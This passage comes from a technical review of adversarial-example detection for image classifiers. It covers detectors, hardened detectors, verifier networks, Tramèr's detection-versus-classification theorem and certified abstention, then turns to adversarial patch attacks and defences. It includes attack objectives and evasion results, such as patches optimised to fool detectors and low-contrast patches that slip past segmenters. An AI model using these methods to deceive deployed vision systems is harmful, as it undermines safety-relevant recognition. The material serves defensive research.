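On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the first two detectors had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.95 against a 20-step attack, and almost the same against a 500-step attack. Yin and colleagues also measured how much an attacker had to change the images to get all of them past the detector at a 5% false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10 the average L2 change was 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the dropout detector. On MNIST it was 5.65, compared with 3.68.

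The longer attack had made little difference, but Tramèr and colleagues' better-aimed attack did. In Yin and colleagues' own tests, the version that uses only the detectors' scores to choose a class had classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 47% for an ordinary adversarially trained classifier. The better-aimed attack lowered that version's accuracy to 37%.

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the training attack was also poorly chosen. The "dog" detector never sees altered dogs in training, so it is not trained to keep giving them a high score. Yin and colleagues name the amount of computation as a major drawback. CIFAR-10 needs ten detectors, each with its own adversarial training, and the full ImageNet would need a thousand.

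### Hardening one detector and leaving the classifier alone

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, returned to a single detector that works from pixels. Their method, RADAR, treats training as a contest:

min_φ E[ max_δ ( L_cls(f(x + δ), y) + L_det(g_φ(x + δ), "adversarial") ) ]

The attacker chooses the perturbation δ that most misleads both the classifier f and the detector g. The defender then adjusts the detector's weights φ to reduce the damage, while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

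The inner problem has the usual weakness of a sum of two losses. The journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) gives one reason for the conflict: a perturbation that does more harm to the classifier also tends to be easier to detect. Lapid and colleagues therefore used Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal attack. Training went as follows:

1. Train the detector on clean images and ordinary PGD images.
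2. Take 32 clean images and make an adversarial copy of each with the orthogonal attack, using the detector's current weights.
3. Update the detector on all 64 images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 20 passes through the training data.

The experiments used six detectors, from VGG-11 to ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet, with ε = 16/255. The table gives averages over the six detectors under the orthogonal attack, with joint success measured at a 5% false-positive rate.

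| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before hardening | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUC after hardening | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Joint success before hardening | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| Joint success after hardening | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Before hardening, all six detectors had a perfect AUC against ordinary PGD, so a designer who tested only that attack would have noticed nothing wrong. After hardening, the detectors also resisted the selective attack, which they had not trained on, and mostly kept an AUC of 0.99 or more when protecting a different classifier. On ImageNet, their average AUC against ordinary PGD fell slightly, from 1.00 to 0.98.

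These results probably overstate the detectors' robustness. In further tests, the attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew. The joint success rate reached 17% for at least one combination of detector and budget, and the VGG-11 detector did worse against smaller perturbations. A competent attack would succeed at least as often with a larger budget, because every perturbation that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. The near-zero success rates when pixels may change by up to 16/255 therefore partly reflect the attack's failure to find adversarial images that exist.

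Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's loss dropped to zero within a few steps before hardening, but levelled off at a much higher value afterwards. They take this as a sign of robustness. It could also mean that the detector's gradients no longer guided the attack well. Planting a known adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it would help to distinguish between these explanations.

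RADAR doesn't change the classifier, but its detector rejects some clean images. The RADAR paper leaves out these rejections when it claims no trade-off with clean accuracy. If the classifier is right on 92.4% of clean images and the detector wrongly rejects 5% of them, the share that get a correct answer could fall to 87.4%. Training also takes much more computation than ordinary adversarial training, which is why the ImageNet test used only 50 classes. All the attacks had an L∞ limit.

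### A second classifier that checks the first

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) propose using a second classifier as the verifier. It is trained to give attacked images their correct labels, rather than to label images as clean or adversarial. The system rejects an image when the second classifier gives too little support to the first one's answer.

Both networks are ResNet-18s. The verifier starts as a copy of the finished classifier, whose weights then stay fixed. For each training image x with correct label y, the procedure picks a wrong class r and uses seven steps of PGD, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, to look for an image x′ that minimises

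CE(f(x′), r) − CE(g(x′), y) + 0.05 · G(x′, r)

CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first term pushes the classifier f towards the wrong class r. The second pushes the verifier g away from the correct label. The third, G, makes the classifier's inner activations resemble those of a clean image of class r.

The verifier then trains on the clean and the altered image together, minimising

CE(g(x), y) + 1.5 · CE(g(x′), y) + 0.5 · KL( f(x) ‖ g(x) )

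The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the verifier's probabilities on the clean image are from the classifier's. It discourages the verifier from drifting away from the classifier on ordinary inputs. Training one model to imitate another in this way is called distillation.

In use, the classifier chooses a class ŷ, and the system computes

A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for ŷ)

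The system rejects an image if A(x) reaches the threshold for the class assigned to that image. Each threshold is the value of A(x) that 95% of clean images assigned to the class fall below, measured on images that neither network trained on. If a class has fewer than 20 such images, the system uses a shared threshold computed from all classes.

Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a cat "dog", while the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.30. The score is 0.70. If 95% of clean images labelled "dog" score below 0.60, the system rejects this image. The threshold for "truck" might be only 0.40, because the verifier usually gives "truck" a high probability on clean images of trucks.

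Flagging every image on which the two networks disagree would cause more false alarms than using the class-specific thresholds, which had a false-positive rate of 5.6%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier is 93.4% accurate and the verifier 85.7%, so they must disagree on at least 7.7% of images.

### How well the verifier resists

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, training it three times on each dataset. The attacker knew both networks and tried to make the classifier choose a specific wrong class. Each test used 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and assigned to the target class after it. The table gives the average bypass rates.

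| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞, 80 steps | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, L∞, 80 steps | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack followed by PGD, L∞ | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| C&W, L2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four other detectors, adapting PGD to each detector's score. Two used the classifier's outputs (its highest probability, and an "energy" score computed from all the logits), one used the Mahalanobis distance, and one was a logistic regression on inner activations. On CIFAR-10, the attacks bypassed these detectors 98% to 100% of the time, whereas the verifier stops about 43% of such attacks.

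The verifier was trained only on PGD, and its results against the other two L∞ attacks were similar. This is only weak evidence that it generalises, because both involve PGD. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the AutoAttack test ends with 80 steps of PGD against the verifier. The similar results mainly suggest that a longer or slightly different search of the same kind wouldn't have found much more.

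The C&W result is much worse, except on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe it as a limit on robustness across types of perturbation, but the size of the perturbation may matter as much. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 change of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. The C&W attack had a limit of 3.0, so it could make larger changes than any the verifier had trained on. STL-10 photographs are 96×96 pixels, and at that size the same L∞ change has an L2 size of about 5.2. This is above the C&W limit, which may be why the verifier did better on STL-10. Whichever explanation is right, an attacker on CIFAR-10 or SVHN who isn't bound by the L∞ limit can get past the verifier almost every time.

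A better training attack might improve the verifier. To get an altered cat accepted as a dog, an attacker must make the verifier give "dog" a high probability. But the second term of the training attack only pushes the verifier away from "cat", so the attack may push it towards "truck" instead, and the system would still reject that image. Yin and colleagues' attack was inefficient in a similar way.

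### What the training and the signatures contribute

Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed parts of the method to find out which ones matter. When they left out training on adaptive attacks, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%, and the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.01. (The 53.8% differs from the 57.2% in the table, probably because it comes from a single training run.) A second network by itself therefore gives practically no protection. Removing distillation left the AUC about the same but made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

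The "signatures" in the paper's title matter less. A signature describes the usual inner activations of clean images of one class. For each class c, the method selects up to 256 activations that best separate real members of the class from adversarial examples aimed at it. It records each activation's median μ and normal spread ρ, and measures how far an image is from the signature:

d_c(x) = (1/K) Σⱼ h( (aⱼ(x) − μ_cj) / ρ_cj )

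Here aⱼ is the j-th of the K selected activations. The function h(q) is q²/2 when |q| is below 1 and |q| − 1/2 when it is larger, which keeps one extreme activation from dominating the sum. If an activation has a median of 2 and a spread of 0.5, a value of 2.25 adds 0.125 to the sum, and a value of 3 adds 1.5. The term G in the training attack is small when an image's distances from the target's signature and from the other signatures are all typical of the target class.

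Training the verifier on adversarial examples that look normal inside the network made it less resistant to PGD attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed these examples by setting the weight of G to zero, the bypass rate under PGD fell from 57.2% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.4% to 53.2% on SVHN. The AUC rose by 4 or 5 percentage points on both datasets. Against C&W, the bypass rate hardly changed.

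The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images, more on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN, and a single test with another CNN, DenseNet121, showed the same pattern. This has little practical value here because the system takes its answers from the classifier, and the thresholds keep false positives near 5% regardless of the verifier's accuracy. A more accurate verifier would help if it allowed stricter thresholds that caught more attacks, but the lower AUC indicates that it didn't.

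### Is it better than training the classifier?

The verifier needs a second forward pass for every image, but the system took only about 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, which is fast enough for most applications. False positives are a greater problem. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, the verifier will catch about 43 of them and wrongly reject about 5,500 clean images, or roughly 130 for each attack it catches. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detects only 21.5% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

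A defender could instead train the classifier itself on attacks, without rejecting any inputs. The best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained classifiers, is 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averages the results of 98 classifiers from the same leaderboard. The table compares these results with the verifier's at the same budget. An asterisk marks figures calculated from published ones.

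| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean images answered correctly | Attacked images answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with verifier | 88–93%* | 52–60%* |
| Average of 98 adversarially trained classifiers | 87.5% | 46.6%* |
| Best adversarially trained classifier | 93.7% | 26.3%* |

The ranges for the verifier allow for uncertainty about which clean images it rejects and whether it accepts those that the classifier gets wrong. The comparison also favours the verifier, because its attacker had to produce one particular wrong class, while any wrong class counts as a success on the leaderboard.

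The best classifier benefits from a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic training images. Tramèr and colleagues report that a network the size of the verifier's reaches just over 40% accuracy after adversarial training, so it misclassifies almost 60% of attacked images. That is close to the verifier's result, as one might expect, since the verifier is itself an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The table also makes RADAR's figures harder to believe. Lapid and colleagues report that RADAR handles 99.8% of attacked images correctly at the same budget, counting rejections as correct.

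Leaderboard figures can also be too high. Bunzel gives an accuracy of 75.28% under attack for the most robust model, MeanSparse, but RobustBench now lists 73.10% as the model's best known robust accuracy, after a better-adapted attack.

Bechtle and colleagues found that a detector did better than adversarial training on simulated particle collisions. Their attacks came from other training runs and didn't target the detector, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who adapts.

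The verifier's main advantage is that the classifier keeps its accuracy. Bunzel found that adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate on clean images than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. (The CIFAR-100 gap was 14 points when counting only classifiers of the same design.) Rejecting about 5% of clean images is a smaller loss, especially if a person or a second photograph can resolve the doubtful cases.

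An ordinary network and a robust one can also be combined without rejecting any inputs. MixedNUTS, which has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers at 95.2%, blends a robust and a non-robust classifier into a single answer.

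## Is detecting a tampered input easier than classifying it correctly?

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that there is a limit to how much easier detecting a tampered image can be than classifying it correctly. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. The conversion needs no new training data, but it may need an impractical amount of computation. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier because it only requires flagging the image, not recovering the right answer.

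In the theorem, a classifier with a detector is robust on an image if it labels the clean original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Rejecting the clean original counts as a failure. The system's robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which it is robust.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose an attacker has moved an original image x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier sees only x̂ and works as follows:

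1. Run the system with the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

If the system is robust on x at distance ε, the search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The label it finds is also correct. Any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ satisfies

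d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

where d is the distance. So x′ is within ε of the original, where the system labels every image it accepts correctly. The same argument covers step 1, since x̂ is also within ε of x.

Suppose images are points on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 5. The system answers "cat" between −0.5 and 0.5, answers "dog" between 4.5 and 5.5, and rejects everything else. It is robust at ε = 4, because moving either image by up to 4 never takes it into the other's zone. If an attacker moves the cat by 1.8, the system rejects that point, so the classifier searches within 2 of it, from −0.2 to 3.8. The only accepted points there lie between −0.2 and 0.5, so it answers "cat". If the attacker could move the cat by 3, the search would run from 1 to 5 and find only "dog" points, which is why the budget has to be halved.

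Real systems fail on some images, and the theorem allows for this. Let α be the share of clean images that the system mislabels or rejects, and β the share of images on which it isn't robust at ε. The proof works image by image, so the new classifier can only fail where the original system also fails. It is therefore wrong on at most α of clean images and at most β of images attacked within ε/2. If α is 10% and β is 25%, the classifier gets at least 90% of clean images and at least 75% of attacked ones right.

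Tramèr compares the method to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, a defender can use a classifier that is robust at ε/2 to build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input x̂ if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose the detector accepts x̂, which is within ε of x. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust around x. It must give x̂ the same label, since the detector would otherwise have rejected x̂, so the label of x̂ is also correct.

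A classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on clean images as the detector was. But a detector built from a classifier rejects every clean image that lies too close to a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean images may fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) found a similar trade-off for two-class problems, where greater robustness reduces performance on clean inputs whatever rule the defender uses to reject inputs.

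Withstanding twice the attack budget is still a real gain. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data correctly classified about 79% of images attacked with an L∞ budget of 4/255. With unlimited computation, a defender could have turned it into a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. Classifiers from the same work reach only about 64% at 8/255 on RobustBench. But the detector would also have classified only about 79% of clean images correctly.

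### Checking fourteen published detectors

The theorem gives a quick test of whether a detector's reported results are plausible. If a model with a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, the theorem implies that a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the previous best of 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors.

Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated it from other figures:

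robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − share of attacks missed − error rate on clean images

A detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a false-positive rate of 20% on CIFAR-10 and missed 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4. The classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves 56%, which is a lower bound because an image that fails in two ways counts twice. This result implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, whereas the best known classifier reached 10%.

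For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table gives six of the 14.

| Detector | Data | Detector's budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| One detector per class (Yin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
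| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Original Mahalanobis detector | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Random noise (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

If a detector's reported result is above that of the best known classifier, either its designers made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing or the detector is weaker than it appears. Tramèr considers the second far more likely, since many of these detectors are simple statistical tests and attackers later broke several of them.

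The figures are high mainly because most designers tested only fixed attacks, while the check treats their results as claims about every attack within the budget. This is a little unfair to designers such as Grosse and colleagues, whose figures may well be right for the attacks they tested. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, but it was evidently too weak. On MNIST, they reported good detection at an L2 budget of 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 3 with a real 8.

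Passing the check is no evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise detector passed it even though Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

### Repeating the check with current figures

Classifiers have improved since 2022, so detectors now have a higher standard to meet. On RobustBench, the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 30 percentage points below the current best. The table adds the best RobustBench result for CIFAR-100 and Bunzel's averages for four groups of adversarially trained classifiers. The last column gives the detector budget to compare with each row. A dash marks a missing figure.

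| Data and classifier's budget | Best robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Comparable detector budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 73.7% | 53.4% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | – | 76.4% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 42.7% | 32.1% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | – | 46.7% | 8/255 |

At least some of the older results still look implausible. The original Mahalanobis detector implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, but no classifier on the leaderboard can exceed 73.7% at that budget, because robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. Another of the 14 detectors, by Ma and Liu (2019), implies a classifier with 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, which is higher than any listed classifier's accuracy even on clean images.

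RADAR, Lapid and colleagues' hardened detector, is a convenient case for a new check because they tested it on CIFAR-10 at exactly 16/255. Given a false-positive rate of 5%, a joint success rate of about 1% and a classifier that is wrong on 7.6% of clean images, the robust accuracy with detection is at least

100% − 5% − 1% − 7.6% = 86.4%

This implies a classifier with 86.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost 13 percentage points above the best known. The gap is further evidence that their adaptive attack missed many adversarial examples. The 2026 verifier's results don't give the same reason for doubt, since they imply a robust accuracy of only about 31% at 4/255.

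### What the theorem leaves open

Detection could still be much easier in practice, because the theorem does not account for how much computation the conversion needs. Step 2 searches through every image within ε/2, which for a CNN is an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably. A fast, robust detector might therefore exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make a classifier much more robust by using extra computation when it runs, so even a slow classifier of this kind would be a surprise. Some evidence suggests that data matter more than computation. Researchers have proved that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more training examples, however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty seems to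 be generalising to new ones.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) constructs tasks in which extra computation at the time of use makes a defence robust. The defence receives the attacker's input, which contains an encrypted record of a long calculation, and continues the calculation from where the attacker stopped. Ordinary defences with the same training budget remain open to attack. These tasks rely on cryptography and don't resemble image classification, so they show that extra computation can help in principle, but not that it helps a CNN classify photographs.

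The theorem also assumes the worst possible attack within the budget, so it doesn't apply to attackers who know too little to find that attack. SRNet stopped 93% of PGD attacks that weren't designed to evade it, which doesn't contradict the theorem. A detector may therefore be worth having against attackers with so little knowledge, even if it fails the plausibility check.

The theorem also doesn't cover changes of unlimited size, or changes whose size doesn't behave like a distance. The proof relies on two changes of ε/2 adding up to a change of at most ε. It doesn't work if the attacker may replace one square patch of the image with anything, because two patches in opposite corners don't add up to one slightly larger patch.

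Transduction, another way around the theorem, lets the system learn from the test images before classifying them. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combined transduction with rejection and reported 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the best ordinary classifier had 66.6%. They also proved that, for suitable data, adding rejection to transduction can triple the size of the changes a system tolerates, though their method may fail to find a model that meets the conditions. The practical advantage has since almost disappeared, because the best classifier on RobustBench gets 73.7% without rejecting anything or seeing the test images in advance.

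### Detectors with a guarantee

Some detectors come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image, which removes doubt about whether the attack used in testing was strong enough. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, train a classifier and can often prove that its label for an image stays the same under every change up to ε. The system rejects any image for which the proof fails. If an attacker has moved an image across a class boundary, the original lies within ε and has a different label, so the proof must fail. The system therefore catches every adversarial example within the budget, but it also rejects some clean images.

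In 2021, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, trained a classifier and detector together by adding an "abstain" class. Unlike Grosse and colleagues' extra class, this one comes with a proof. The system counts as verified on an image with correct label y if

max( z_y − z_k , z_a − z_k ) ≥ 0

for every wrong class k and every change within ε, where z gives the logits and a is the abstain class. In words, no wrong class may ever beat both the correct answer and "abstain". If an altered cat has logits of 2 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 4 for "abstain", the condition holds because the system rejects the image.

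Nobody can test every change separately, so the method uses interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and upper bound on the value of each unit in the network. A pixel value of 0.5 with a budget of 0.1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a unit that doubles it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. These intervals are often wider than necessary. If two units both copy the pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The error tends to grow with each layer, so the method may fail to verify an image that is safe.

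Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, used several abstain classes instead of one. They illustrated the benefit with data on a line, where clean values lie around 0 and attacked values around −10 and 10. A single abstain class with a linear score can cover only one side, so about 34% of decisions are wrong, compared with fewer than 10% when each side has its own class. In real training, several abstain classes tended to learn the same thing, so Baharlouei and colleagues added a penalty for classes that the network hardly uses.

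The table compares these detectors on CIFAR-10 with a certified classifier that has no detector. The classifier's figures are for half the stated L∞ budget, in line with the theorem.

| System | Verified at 8/255 | Clean images correct | Verified at 16/255 | Clean images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified classifier, half the budget | 39% | – | 33% | – |
| One abstain class | 36% | 44% | 32% | 34% |
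| Several abstain classes, interval bounds | 39% | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Several abstain classes, tighter bounds | 42% | 43% | 37% | 34% |

The detectors do about as well as the classifier does at half the budget, as we would expect from the theorem if neither approach had a hidden advantage. Tramèr, who compared the classifier with the single-abstain detector, warns that the theorem is less informative about certified systems. A defender with unlimited time could certify any robust classifier by checking every possible change, so it wouldn't be surprising if a slow classifier had much better guarantees.

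At 16/255, the systems with several abstain classes are verified on more images than they label correctly without an attack. This is possible because an image also counts as verified if the system abstains on the clean original. Under Tramèr's measure, that abstention would be a failure, so robust accuracy with detection can't exceed the 34% of clean images that the system labels correctly.

The 42% at 8/255 also needs some caution, because Baharlouei and colleagues report that PGD succeeded on 60.3% of images against a system with almost the same clean accuracy. That would leave at most 39.7% safe, so the two figures can't both describe the same network by the same measure. The 39% from interval bounds is consistent with the PGD result.

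Such guarantees reduce accuracy on clean images. Even at 8/255, these systems label fewer than half of them correctly, compared with 93.7% for the best adversarially trained classifier. Baharlouei and colleagues tested only small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they expect larger datasets with more classes to need many more abstain classes.

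## Can CNNs find visible adversarial patches?

A patch attack changes one small region of an image and leaves every other pixel alone. Inside the region the attacker may use any colours, so the tampering is often plain to see. If m is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and δ is the attacker's pattern, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

The perturbation budget is therefore an area, such as 2% of the image, and individual pixels may change without limit.

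Brown and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) that an attacker can print an adversarial patch as a sticker. One patch works on many different images. In the example reproduced in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a classifier mistakes a banana for a toaster when the patch is in view.

A sticker has to work at angles and in light that the attacker can't choose. According to *AdvScene* (2026), attackers commonly optimise the patch over random rotations, sizes, positions, perspectives and brightness levels. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write the goal as

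minimise over δ: E[ L(f(A(x, δ, t)), y) ] + λ · TV(δ)

Here A pastes the patch onto image x after a random transformation t, and E averages over images and transformations. If the attacker wants to hide a person, L can be the network's confidence that a person is there. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns. Even with averaging over transformations, Brown and colleagues' sticker works best within 20 degrees of upright.

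### Segment and Complete

Many patch attacks target object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and label them. (Despite the name, they don't look for tampering.) Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, protect an object detector by finding the patch and blacking it out:

1. A segmentation CNN gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch and marks those above 0.5.
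2. A shape-completion step extends the marked area to cover the whole patch.
3. The system sets the covered pixels to zero.
4. The object detector, which needs no retraining, runs on the masked image.

The segmentation CNN is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to gather context and then enlarges it to give an output for every pixel. It first trained on 50,000 images with ready-made patches. The second stage, called self adversarial training, used PGD to make new patches that attacked the segmenter's current weights. This stage needs neither the object detector nor labelled objects, because the training label is the patch's location.

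Shape completion relies on knowing the shape of the patches, for example that they are square. It compares every possible s × s square with the marked area and counts the pixels where the two differ. If that count divided by s² is at most a limit γ, it masks the whole square.

Suppose the patch is 10 × 10 pixels and the segmenter misses its two leftmost columns, marking 80 of the 100 pixels. The true square differs from the marked area by 20 pixels, a ratio of 0.2. The squares one and two columns further right also differ by 20 pixels, because they include a clean column for each missed column they leave out. With γ = 0.2, the system masks all three squares, an area 12 columns wide that covers the whole patch and 20 clean pixels.

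This guarantee holds only if the segmenter's error is within the limit. In practice, γ starts at 0.1 and rises until some square qualifies. A decoy that matches a square early could therefore stop the search before it reaches the real patch.

The main test used 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

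| Patch size in pixels | No defence | Attacker ignores the segmenter | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 49.0 | – | – |
| 75 × 75 | 19.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| 100 × 100 | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| 125 × 125 | 9.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |

The defence left the mAP on clean images at 49.0. Against the fully informed attacker with a 100 × 100 patch, it recovered about 86% of the lost mAP. Most of this recovery came from self adversarial training, the second stage of the segmenter's training, which raised the mAP under this attack to 40.5, from 18.7 with the first stage alone. Shape completion added the last 3.5 points.

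The adaptive attack needed gradients through several yes-or-no thresholds, so Liu, Levine and colleagues calculated them as if each threshold had a constant slope. They also tried two other versions of the attack and kept the strongest. But they placed each patch at random, while a real attacker can choose the spot. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pasted ten patches at every second pixel position on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found stable locations where patches do the most damage.

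### Patches that escape the segmenter

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences against patches that hide people from object detectors, and found that adaptive attacks easily bypass Segment and Complete. In the original test, however, an adaptive attack caused only a small loss. Its patches were optimised separately for each image, which should make them stronger than patches that must work on any image, so the original attack may have missed patches that would have worked.

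The defence that held up best in the benchmark, PAD, uses a large general-purpose segmentation model. Zheng and colleagues say PAD resisted attacks because it is difficult to optimise through that model, so a better attack might still succeed. PAD takes about 30 seconds to process each image.

Natural-looking patches evade detection even when attackers haven't adapted them to the defence. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, so a low number means a successful attack. AdvPatch is an ordinary, garish patch, while GNAP and DM-NAP use image generators to make patches that resemble natural pictures. NutNet, the defence with the best average in the benchmark, uses a generative model to find regions unlike clean images.

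| Patch | No defence | Segment and Complete | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 81.3 |

Segment and Complete found almost none of the GNAP patches, but these also did much less harm to begin with. The gap in detection seems to come largely from the training data. Retraining the same segmenter on a wider collection of patches raised precision under GNAP from 70.0 to 76.9 on a held-out test set. Under AdvCloak, an attack missing from the new training data, precision rose from 4.2 to 71.3.

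A low-contrast patch can evade segmentation and remain a strong attack. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) place the patch where the classifier is sensitive but a person would hardly notice a change, such as on a busy texture. They brighten or darken the pixels there without altering their basic colour, and penalise changes that people would see. Their patches measured 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. The 28 participants in a study picked out only 4.2% of them.

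The next table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled "toaster" after each defence processed them. The attacker knew the classifier but did not optimise against the defences. Masked PGD may change each value inside the patch by at most 16/255.

| Defence | Brown and colleagues' patch | Masked PGD | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Segment and Complete | 2.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
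| Jedi | 46.8% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 95.7% | 99.8% |

Segment and Complete stopped most of the masked PGD patches, so faintness alone can't explain the 100%. However, those patches were easier to see, and people spotted 94.5% of them. The segmenter had trained on patches with unlimited contrast, and Liu, Levine and colleagues had noticed that it did worse on fainter ones. They suggested training it on lower-contrast patches, which might recover some of the lost performance.

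Jedi looks for regions with unusually high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, and fills them in. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that it finds 90% of patches on average and recovers from up to 94% of successful attacks. It does much worse against IAP, so such averages depend on which patches the test includes.

Several patches at once are also difficult to detect because many methods look for one compact region. *SpaNN* (2025) reports detection accuracy of at least 96.6% on image classification and 86.1% on object detection, regardless of the number of patches. With 86.1% accuracy on a balanced test set, the detector could still miss up to 28% of attacks.

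An attacker can also cover a whole garment with an adversarial texture, which leaves no small region to remove. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that earlier defences against physical attacks had apparently been tested only on patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) presents an intermediate attack, a patch that blends into the clothing around it.

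### Tests with printed patches

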